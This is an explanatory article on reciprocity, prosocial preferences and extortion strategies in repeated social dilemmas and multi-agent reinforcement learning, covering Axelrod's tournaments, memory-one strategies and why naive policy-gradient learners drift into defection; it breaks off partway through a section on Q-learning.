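# Reciprocity and Prosocial Preferences in Multi-Agent Learning: How Learning Agents Cooperate, and When Defectors Exploit Them

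## The games and the terms: why cooperation is hard for self-interested players

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents act in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own numerical reward. When one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess, agents that pursue only their own reward learn to play very well. The same approach can produce poor results in general-sum games, where the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so both can gain or both can lose. Some of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player has a reason to act selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Two firms competing on price face this problem, as do neighbours who share a lake and decide how much fertiliser to put on their gardens.

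Researchers have mostly used two ideas to get learning agents to cooperate in such games. An agent can make its cooperation depend on how its partner behaves (reciprocity), or count its partner's reward as part of its own (a prosocial preference). "Partner" here means the other player, whatever its aims. Both ideas are much older than machine learning and rely on a few concepts from game theory.

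### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation studied the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the player's own payoff comes first.

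| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, the "temptation" payoff, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, call these values "conventional"; Robert Axelrod used them in the computer tournament for which he invited entries in 1979. The order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers, but mutual cooperation must usually also give each player more than the two would average by taking turns exploiting each other, which here is 2.5.

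A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most against a given partner policy. Defecting is the best response to a cooperator, because it earns 5 instead of 3, and to a defector, because it earns 1 instead of 0. It is also the best response when the player is unsure what its partner will do. If the player expects cooperation with probability $p$, defecting earns $1 + 4p$ on average and cooperating earns $3p$. The difference, $1 + p$, is always positive and grows as the player becomes more confident that its partner will cooperate.

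A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, has exactly one, in which both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

### The Stag Hunt

The Stag Hunt looks similar but behaves quite differently. Two hunters can catch a stag if both hunt it, or each can forage alone for a smaller but certain reward. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a version in its first experiments where a joint hunt pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone pays a lower amount $g$, which the paper varies.

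| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts** | 2, 2 | $g$, 1 |
| **Player forages** | 1, $g$ | 1, 1 |

Each player does best to hunt if the other hunts and to forage if the other forages. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and both players prefer the one where they hunt. Mutual cooperation needs no enforcement here because once both hunt, neither has any reason to stop.

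What it needs is confidence. A player who expects the partner to hunt with probability $p$ earns $2p + (1-p)g$ on average by hunting and 1 by foraging, so hunting pays only if $p$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{1-g}{2-g}.$$

If hunting alone yields 0, hunting is worthwhile when the partner is at least 50% likely to hunt. That threshold rises to two-thirds if hunting alone yields −1, and to five-sixths if it yields −4. Game theorists call foraging "risk-dominant" when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt or forage, which in this game is true whenever $g$ is below 0. Some doubt in one player is then enough to lead both to the worse equilibrium, because the doubtful player forages, and the partner sees this, becomes more doubtful and forages too.

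*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two motives for defecting. A player may defect out of greed, because exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one, or out of fear, because cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting too. The Stag Hunt involves only fear, while the Prisoner's Dilemma involves both. Making a player more confident that its partner will cooperate therefore encourages cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but not in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the same reason, an algorithm that reliably learns to hunt stag with its partner may not cooperate in games where exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff.

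Definitions of "social dilemma" differ on whether the Stag Hunt counts. Leibo and colleagues include it because their definition requires only greed or fear. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) excludes it by using the term only for games in which no fully cooperative pair of policies is an equilibrium. It is therefore worth checking which definition a general claim about social dilemmas uses.

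### Repetition, and why it settles less than one might hope

Players who meet repeatedly can base each move on earlier ones. The best-known rule for doing this is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Whether such rules can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends first on how the game ends.

Suppose both players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 they have no future cooperation to preserve, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so both defect in round 99 as well, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, assumes that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people behave much the same in long games of fixed length as in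 games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds.

The argument has no starting point if the players never know which round is the last. The standard way to model this is with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where a reward that arrives $t$ rounds from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. John Nash noted in the early 1950s that one can also read $\gamma$ as a fixed chance that the game continues after each round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the game has a 10% chance of stopping after each round and an expected length of ten rounds.

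Suppose two players both use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting forever. Cooperating throughout is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ to each. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 immediately and no more than 1 in each later round, for a total of at most $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Defecting is no better than cooperating as long as $\gamma$ is at least one half. So players who care only about their own payoff can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium if they are patient enough.

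But patient players can also sustain many outcomes other than mutual cooperation. Roughly, the folk theorems show that any average payoffs the game can produce can be reached in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the amount its partner could hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, qualifies. So does an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 4. The player with 1.5 still does better than in the permanent mutual defection that would follow if it refused. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because defecting in every round, whatever has happened before, is a best response to a partner who does the same.

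This means that we can learn very little about how well two agents do from a proof or an experiment in which they "converge to an equilibrium". Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, treat the choice among equilibria as one of the two basic difficulties of learning in general-sum games. The other is that every agent's partners are also changing. The Stag Hunt is again different, because repeating it creates no better equilibrium, as Peysakhovich and Lerer remark. Joint hunting is already an equilibrium of the single round, and no outcome beats it.

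### From matrices to Markov games

A matrix game with two moves is a poor model of most things an agent might do, so researchers usually use a richer model, the Markov game. A Markov game has a set of states (such as the players' positions on a board), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the players' actions, and a reward for each player at every step. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state.

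A policy is a player's rule for acting: for each state it gives the probability of each action. A value function gives the total discounted reward that player $i$ can expect from a state $s$ onwards when the two players follow the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t} \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi_1, \pi_2\right].$$

Best response and Nash equilibrium keep their meaning, with values in place of payoffs.

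Policy-gradient learning is a common way to improve a policy by experience. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The agent plays some games, and after each it shifts $\theta$ so that actions become more likely in proportion to the reward that came after them. In symbols, the agent follows an estimate of the slope of its expected total reward $J$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right],$$

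where $a_t$ is the action taken at step $t$ and $G_t$ the discounted reward that the agent collects from that step on. In its plain form the rule takes the partner as given, like the walls of the board, and that is a large part of why agents that use it tend to end in defection.

Markov games usually have no single action that means "cooperate". In Gathering, a game built by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples and can fire beams at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while, which leaves all the apples to the shooter. The available actions are moving, turning, firing and standing still. Because a single shot proves little and policies can be more or less aggressive, Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. They choose a measure of conduct, such as how often a policy fires, then label policies below a low threshold cooperative and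 those above a high threshold defecting. Policies in between get no label. They then have policies of both kinds play each other and enter the average rewards in a two-by-two table. If the four averages satisfy the inequalities of a matrix social dilemma, the Markov game is a "sequential social dilemma".

Lerer and Peysakhovich define a pair of policies as cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' values. This definition works neatly in symmetric games but, as they acknowledge, doesn't specify how the players should divide the gains.

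Their main test bed was the Coin Game, which they call Coins and which many later papers also use. Two players, one red and one blue, move on a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear from time to time. A player gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best jointly if each takes only coins of its own colour, but each does better in the short term by taking every coin it can.

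A rough calculation shows that the game's payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that half the coins are red and that each player gets half of the coins both pursue. If both take only their own colour, each earns 0.5 points per coin that appears. If both grab everything, each collects half the coins but loses 2 points on a quarter of all coins, for an average of 0. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same average. If only one grabs everything, that player earns 0.75 and the restrained player loses 0.25. Trained agents' payoffs follow the same order. The averages that Lerer and Peysakhovich report imply that a whole test game was worth about 109 points to a lone defector, 68 to each of two cooperators, 2 to each of two defectors and −56 to a lone cooperator.

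The Coin Game also shows that reciprocity requires memory. The board displays where the coins and players are, but not who took whose coin earlier. A policy that responds only to the current board cannot reward past restraint or respond to past theft, so the agent needs either a network that retains information from earlier steps or a running tally of what its partner has done.

### Two ways to be cooperative

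Reciprocity is a rule about behaviour. An agent that follows it is a conditional cooperator: it cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors. It may care about nothing except its own reward. A prosocial preference is a change in what the agent values, and it leaves open how the agent will then behave. Peysakhovich and Lerer write it as

$$U_i = (1-\alpha) R_i + \alpha R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's own reward, $R_j$ the partner's, and $\alpha$ the weight on the partner. At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it gives both rewards equal weight, and at 1 it ignores its own.

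In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and defects from then on, so it scores 9 points and the defector scores 14. A prosocial agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ values cooperating with a defector at half of 0 plus half of 5, or 2.5, and values mutual defection at 1. It therefore cooperates in all ten rounds and scores 0 points, while the defector scores 50. This is a clear case of exploitation, because the partner gains by defecting while the agent loses by continuing to cooperate. The prosocial agent still chose correctly by its own standard, since cooperating gave the higher total reward in every round.

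With these payoffs, an agent prefers to cooperate with a defector once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, but with a cooperator only once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the reverse of reciprocity. Above 0.4, it is an unconditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates whatever its partner does.

Two copies of tit-for-tat cooperate in every round, and so do two copies of the agent with $\alpha = 0.5$. In both cases, each player earns 3 points per round. The difference between the two designs shows only when the partner defects.

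## Reciprocal strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: tit-for-tat, forgiveness and extortion

Long before researchers trained agents to respond to a defecting partner, they wrote strategies by hand and played them against each other, most famously in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

### Axelrod's tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to each submit a program. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose its moves at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would each score 600 points in a match, and two that always defected would each score 200. The winner was the program with the most points over all its matches, regardless of how many matches it won. Axelrod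 (1980) presented the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* as a "primer" on playing the game well.

Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which came first with an average of 504 points per match. Amnon Rapoport, a different researcher, and his colleagues later reanalysed the results and reprinted the full score table, which shows that tit-for-tat did not outscore any of its partners. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it can draw level but never get ahead. It won by scoring close to 600 points with most of its partners.

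The eight programs that were never the first to defect took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Joss, a variant of tit-for-tat that occasionally defected against a cooperating partner, illustrates why the others scored lower. It beat tit-for-tat by 230 points to 225, but each would have scored 600 if both had always cooperated. Each unprovoked defection led to a retaliation, which led to another.

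Axelrod then published these results and invited entries for a second tournament. As he reports in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), tit-for-tat won again in a field of 62 entrants, who could all learn from the first tournament. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, so they could not plan to defect in the last round.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is nice, meaning it never defects first, which avoids needless conflict. It is provokable, because it answers a defection at once, which discourages the partner from defecting again. It is forgiving, because it cooperates again as soon as the partner does. And it is clear, so a partner can work out what it is doing and see the benefit of cooperating.

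The evidence for niceness is stronger than the evidence for tit-for-tat. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to test a different format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these contests, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. Tit-for-tat's original lead over the other nice programs came largely from its matches with two entries that were not nice. It scored 597 against each, while another nice program scored only 158 against one of them.

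Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the second tournament's surviving Fortran code running again and played the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time, so its original victory was likely but not certain. A more elaborate variant of tit-for-tat by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The same team then entered every strategy available in a modern software library. According to the summary in *A new preprint* (2025), the best program from Axelrod's tournament came 16th, behind strategies that researchers had mostly produced by automated training.

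Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, varied the competitors much more widely, running 45,686 tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. In tournaments of fixed length without noise, tit-for-tat's median finish was about a third of the way down the ranking. In another set, a match could end after any round, with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each tournament. There the top places went mostly to strategies that defect a great deal, including one that always defects. These strategies no longer dominated the top places when the analysis was limited to tournaments with less than a 10% chance of ending after each round. A short expected future changes which strategy scores best against a reciprocator, and for tit-for-tat we can calculate the effect exactly.

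### When it pays to cooperate with tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on its partner's last move. The partner is therefore always in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to either cooperate or defect. This leaves three plans worth comparing at the start of the game.

Always cooperating is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ and always defecting is worth $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, as against grim trigger, where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The partner can also alternate, defecting in one round and cooperating in the next. An alternating partner gets 5 by defecting against a cooperator, then 0 while it takes its punishment, then 5 again, because tit-for-tat has forgiven it. This plan is worth

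$$5 + 0\cdot\gamma + 5\gamma^2 + 0\cdot\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

As with grim trigger, cooperating does at least as well as permanent defection when $\gamma \geq 1/2$. It does at least as well as alternating when $3(1+\gamma) \geq 5$, so when $\gamma \geq 2/3$. The second condition is stricter, so it decides the matter. At $\gamma = 0.6$, for instance, permanent defection is worth 6.5 and cooperation 7.5, but alternating is worth about 7.8. (Below $\gamma = 1/4$, permanent defection is the best of the three.)

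Sustaining cooperation takes a more patient partner under tit-for-tat than under grim trigger, because tit-for-tat forgives. A partner who defects can restore cooperation by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round, so defecting is worthwhile for a fairly impatient partner.

### Is a pair of tit-for-tat players in equilibrium?

Two papers on learning agents contradict each other on whether two players who both choose tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich write that they are not, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues write that they are in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

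Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round. A second tit-for-tat player earns the same, because neither player ever sees a defection to copy. If $\gamma$ is at least 2/3, no strategy earns more, so both are best responses. Two tit-for-tat players are then in a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching, even though always cooperating would earn just as much. So Meulemans and colleagues are right, provided that the players are patient enough.

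Lerer and Peysakhovich's remark still points to a real weakness. A tit-for-tat player loses nothing by becoming an unconditional cooperator as long as its partner also plays tit-for-tat. The payoffs therefore give neither player a reason to stay ready to retaliate, and a player that would no longer retaliate is easy to exploit.

Mutual tit-for-tat also fails the stricter test of subgame perfection, which requires each player's rule to be a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players would never reach if both followed their rules. Suppose that player A has just cooperated while player B defected. Under tit-for-tat, A now defects while B cooperates, then they swap, and they alternate like this forever. A's payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth $5/(1-\gamma^2)$. If A instead overlooks the defection and cooperates once more, both cooperate from then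 on, and A's payoffs are worth $3/(1-\gamma)$.

These are the same two quantities as before, so A does better by overlooking the defection whenever $\gamma$ is above 2/3. Above that threshold, the threat of retaliation keeps the players cooperating, but neither would want to carry it out. At exactly 2/3, A is indifferent, but mutual tit-for-tat still fails after a round in which both players defected. It has them defect forever, and either would do better by cooperating in the next round. With these payoffs, mutual tit-for-tat is therefore never subgame perfect.

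### What mistakes do

If each move has a small probability of coming out wrong, players will sometimes defect without planning to. Two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating. When one of them defects by mistake, they begin taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. They continue until the next mistake, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to leave both defecting. If both are defecting, another mistake returns them to the alternating pattern.

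In the long run the four possible outcomes of a round occur equally often, so each player averages

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25$$

points per round instead of 3. This is also what two players would get by tossing coins. Making the mistakes rarer doesn't raise the long-run average at all, because it lengthens the bad phases as much as the good ones. It only helps if the game ends before the first few mistakes.

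Generous tit-for-tat repairs this by cooperating with probability $g$ after its partner defects, and always cooperating after its partner cooperates. For a very patient partner, permanent defection then yields an average of $1 + 4g$ per round, and alternating yields $(5 + 3g)/2$. Neither beats the 3 points from mutual cooperation if $g$ is at most 1/3, a limit again set by the alternating partner. At $g = 1/3$, two such players need about three rounds to return to mutual cooperation after a mistake, and with mistakes in 1% of moves they average about 2.97 points per round.

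The drawback of generous tit-for-tat is that it keeps forgiving a partner who always defects. With $g = 1/3$, it earns about 0.67 per round against such a partner, who earns 2.33. Under plain tit-for-tat, both would earn only 1. The defector would earn more against generous tit-for-tat by cooperating, so a partner who responds to incentives has no reason to defect. But a partner who defects for some other reason can keep exploiting the generous player for as long as the game lasts.

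Win-stay lose-shift, which many papers call Pavlov, repairs mistakes differently. It repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. When two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, the defector gets 5 and defects again, while its partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both return to cooperation.

If win-stay lose-shift defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting because it gets 5 each round. Against a permanent defector, it tries cooperation again every second round, so it averages 0.5 while the defector averages 3, the same as under mutual cooperation. With the conventional payoffs, the rule therefore does not quite deter defection. However patient the partner is, if it discounts future payoffs at all, it does better by always defecting, because it gets its 5 points before its 1.

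*Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) recounts a test that Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod published in 1995. They played these repairs against the 63 programs of the second tournament, with 1% of moves going wrong. Generous tit-for-tat did well, as did contrite tit-for-tat, which doesn't retaliate when it is punished for its own mistaken defection. Win-stay lose-shift did poorly, which is plausible in a field with many programs that would exploit it.

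### Memory-one strategies

Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift are memory-one strategies, which choose each move based only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round, and a first move, which rarely matters in a long game. In the outcomes below, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and its partner defected. The last two columns give average points per round in a long game where mistakes are very rare.

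| Strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Against a copy of itself | Against a permanent defector (own score, defector's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 1, 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.67, 2.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5, 3 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |

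Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player gains nothing from a longer memory against a memory-one opponent. For any long-memory strategy, there is a memory-one strategy that produces the same average scores against that opponent. A partner therefore cannot escape Press and Dyson's strategies by taking more of the game's history into account.

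### Extortion

Press and Dyson found that a memory-one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. They called such strategies zero-determinant, after the determinant that vanishes in their proof. An extortionate strategy is one that enforces

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

where $s_X$ is the extorter's average score, $s_Y$ the partner's, and 1 the payoff from mutual defection. The number $\chi$ is the extortion factor. With $\chi = 3$, whatever the partner gains over mutual defection, the extorter gains three times as much.

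Press and Dyson's example for a factor of 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. The enforcement looks mysterious, but we can check it by counting. In a long game, the extorter must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. It stops cooperating with probability 2/13, or 4/26, after CC, and with probability 1/2, or 13/26, after CD. It resumes cooperating with probability 7/26 after DC and never after DD. If $v$ stands for the share of rounds with each outcome, then

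$$4\,v_{CC} + 13\,v_{CD} = 7\,v_{DC}.$$

The extorter's gain over 1, minus three times the partner's, is $2 - 3 \cdot 2 = -4$ after CC, $-1 - 3 \cdot 4 = -13$ after CD, $4 - 3 \cdot (-1) = 7$ after DC, and 0 after DD. These are the same numbers as in the equation above, so their average over the whole game is zero, and the extorter's average gain is exactly three times the partner's. This holds whatever the partner does, although the partner's choices affect how often each outcome occurs.

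Against an unconditional cooperator, the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. It earns $41/11$, or about 3.73 per round, and its partner earns $21/11$, or about 1.91. This is still the best score the partner can get against the extorter. Always defecting would earn the partner only 1, and any increase in its score raises the extorter's by three times as much. Press and Dyson also simulated partners that improved their own scores in small steps, and all of them ended up cooperating fully.

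The word "extortion" fits because the strategy punishes a partner for anything short of cooperation while returning less than full cooperation itself. It is still a kind of reciprocity, and tit-for-tat belongs to the same family. With $\chi = 1$ and a suitable choice of the remaining parameter, Press and Dyson's formula gives exactly tit-for-tat's probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat makes the two scores equal in a long game, while an extorter links them at a worse rate for the partner. That rate is limited in practice because, as $\chi$ grows, even a fully cooperative partner's score falls towards 1, and the partner no longer has a reason to cooperate.

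A player can even hold its partner to a fixed score. If it cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD, its partner averages exactly 2, whether that partner always cooperates, always defects or does anything else. A player cannot fix its own score this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Extorters do badly against each other. If both enforce a factor of 3, each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end in mutual defection. This helps explain why extortion doesn't win tournaments. Glynatsi and Knight note that in an earlier contest of more than 200 strategies, none of the zero-determinant ones came near the top. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) makes a related argument about evolving populations, where a strategy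 that becomes common plays mostly against itself.

The partner's other defence is to refuse to cooperate. Press and Dyson point out that a partner who understands that the extorter might change its strategy is playing an ultimatum game rather than facing a dilemma about cooperation. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can only accept the division or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. If the partner switches from full cooperation to permanent defection, it loses about 0.91 points per round and the extorter loses about 2.73. Refusal works only if the extorter notices and responds. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", the partner loses points without gaining anything.

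### Generosity, partners and rivals

The same mathematics also produces strategies that are generous. A generous zero-determinant strategy measures both scores from the 3 points of mutual cooperation, not from the 1 point of mutual defection:

$$s_X - 3 = \chi\,(s_Y - 3).$$

With $\chi = 3$, one strategy that enforces this cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 2/11 after CD, 1 after DC and 4/11 after DD. If the partner always cooperates, both get 3. If the partner's average is below 3, the generous player's average falls short of 3 by three times as much. Against a permanent defector, the generous player gets about 0.69 and the defector 2.23.

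A generous strategy gives its partner no reason to defect. The two players can never average more than 3 each, and if one scores below 3, so does the other. The partner therefore cannot get above 3, and reaches 3 only if the generous player does too. Two generous players also recover from mistakes and return to 3 each, whereas two extorters would be stuck at 1. When successful strategies spread through a simulated population, selection tends to favour generous strategies over extortionate ones, because generous strategies do well as they become common.

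In *Partners or rivals?*, Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund (2015) used this contrast to classify strategies. A player with a partner strategy aims for mutual cooperation and ensures that a co-player who wants more than an equal share gets less than 3. A player with a rival strategy, which they also call competitive, ensures that it never gets less than its co-player. The factor-3 extorter is a rival, and the generous strategy is a partner.

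Part of tit-for-tat's appeal is that it meets both definitions in a long game without mistakes, because it makes the two scores equal and equal scores cannot exceed 3. But a strategy that never falls behind cannot accept a lower score to end a cycle of retaliation, so two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 per round once mistakes are possible. Generous tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes only because it sometimes cooperates after a defection, at the risk of finishing behind.

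In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2014) matched each participant with a computer program that played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate programs outscored every person they played, as they must in theory. But they earned less on average than the generous programs, because people withheld some cooperation from extorters, even though this also reduced their own earnings by a smaller amount. Extortion works better against a partner who cares only about its own score, because such a partner would give in.

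## Why agents that learn from their own reward end in defection

The strategies in Axelrod's tournaments were written in advance, so tit-for-tat was ready to retaliate from the first round. A learning agent usually starts with a policy that moves more or less at random, and has to discover reciprocity, like any other strategy, by improving that policy. The simplest such agent is a naive learner, which improves its own reward while treating its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end in mutual defection, even when their policies have enough memory to play tit-for-tat.

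### How the slide begins

Suppose a learner meets a partner that cooperates half the time, whatever happened before. Defecting earns the learner 5 or 1 points, an average of 3 per round, while cooperating earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5. The learner can't affect the partner's next move, so the learner has no reason to give up the extra 1.5 points and shifts towards defection. If the partner is also a naive learner, it shifts the same way.

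More generally, if the learner cooperates with probability $x$ and its partner with probability $y$, the learner's average reward per round is

$$J = 1 - x + 4y - xy.$$

The slope of $J$ in the learner's own $x$ is $-(1+y)$, which is always negative. The slope in the partner's $y$ is $4-x$, which is always positive and larger in magnitude. When both cooperate half the time, a learner that cuts its cooperation rate by one percentage point gains 0.015 points per round, while its partner loses 0.035. If both make the cut, each loses about 0.02. Each learner adjusts only its own cooperation rate, so both keep cutting it and their rewards fall from 2.25 per round towards 1, even though each step improves the learner's reward given what its partner is doing at the time.

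A partner that reciprocates changes this calculation. Let $d$ be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating now still costs $1+y$, but it also raises the learner's expected reward in the next round by $d(4-x)$. If the learner's own later moves don't depend on this one, cooperating pays when

$$\gamma\, d\,(4-x) > 1+y.$$

For tit-for-tat, $d = 1$, and between two full cooperators the condition becomes $\gamma > 2/3$, the same threshold as before. For two agents that each cooperate half the time, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $d$ must exceed 0.48, so the partner would need to cooperate about 74% of the time after cooperation and 26% after defection. A new policy cooperates about half the time after either move, so its $d$ is close to 0, well below this threshold.

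Learning doesn't produce the missing reciprocity either, at least not at first. Against a partner that ignores the past, the push towards defection is equally strong after every outcome, so the learner's four probabilities of cooperating fall together instead of diverging. Mutual cooperation also becomes rare, falling from a quarter of rounds at the start to 1% once each agent cooperates 10% of the time. By then the agents have very little experience of the situation in which they could learn to keep cooperating.

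### Why memory is not enough

A policy that conditions on the last round can represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift, so memory makes cooperative equilibria possible. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and where the learners start affects which equilibrium they reach. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it.

In the Stag Hunt, as Peysakhovich and Lerer describe it, the basins depend on the confidence threshold $p^*$. Two players who both start above it learn to hunt, and two who both start below it learn to forage. If only one starts above it, the result depends on the details of how they learn. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, some starting points also lead to cooperation, but only if the partner already reciprocates to a considerable degree.

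Lerer and Peysakhovich tested how often policy-gradient agents learn to cooperate under conditions that favor cooperation. The agents remembered the previous round, each game began as if both had just cooperated, and each round had only a 5% chance of being the last. The researchers then varied the temptation to defect. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the game was no longer a dilemma, because cooperating was already the better move in a single round. The researchers note that people do learn to cooperate in laboratory games with similar parameters.

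This small experiment is better evidence than the larger ones in the same paper. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained selfish agents 100 times on the Coin Game and 18 times on a version of the video game Pong in which a player loses more by conceding a point than it gains by scoring one. The agents learned to grab every coin and to play to win. But their policies had no memory of the partner's conduct, so there was no cooperative equilibrium for them to learn.

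By another measure, cooperation ought to be easy to reach. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, describe a test from experimental economics in which a player chooses once between grim trigger and permanent defection. The test asks how likely the partner must be to choose grim trigger before the player should do so too. With the conventional payoffs, the answer is

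$$\frac{1-\gamma}{3\gamma - 1},$$

which is only about 6% at $\gamma = 0.9$. A player with that choice should risk grim trigger on very slight evidence, because it loses one round to a defector and gains many rounds of cooperation with a like-minded partner.

Naive learners never face that choice. They adjust the probabilities of individual moves in small steps, and a partly learned grim trigger does very little to deter defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich draw a similar contrast with evolution, where a tit-for-tat mutant in a population of defectors has the whole strategy from the start. The mutant can spread because what it gains from meeting another mutant outweighs the one round it loses to each defector.

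### Sandholm and Crites, 1996

Researchers knew about this difficulty long before they trained neural networks on games with images. In the 1990s, Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, which was then a recent method. A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward it will get if it makes move $a$ in situation $s$. After each round it updates the estimate for the move it made:

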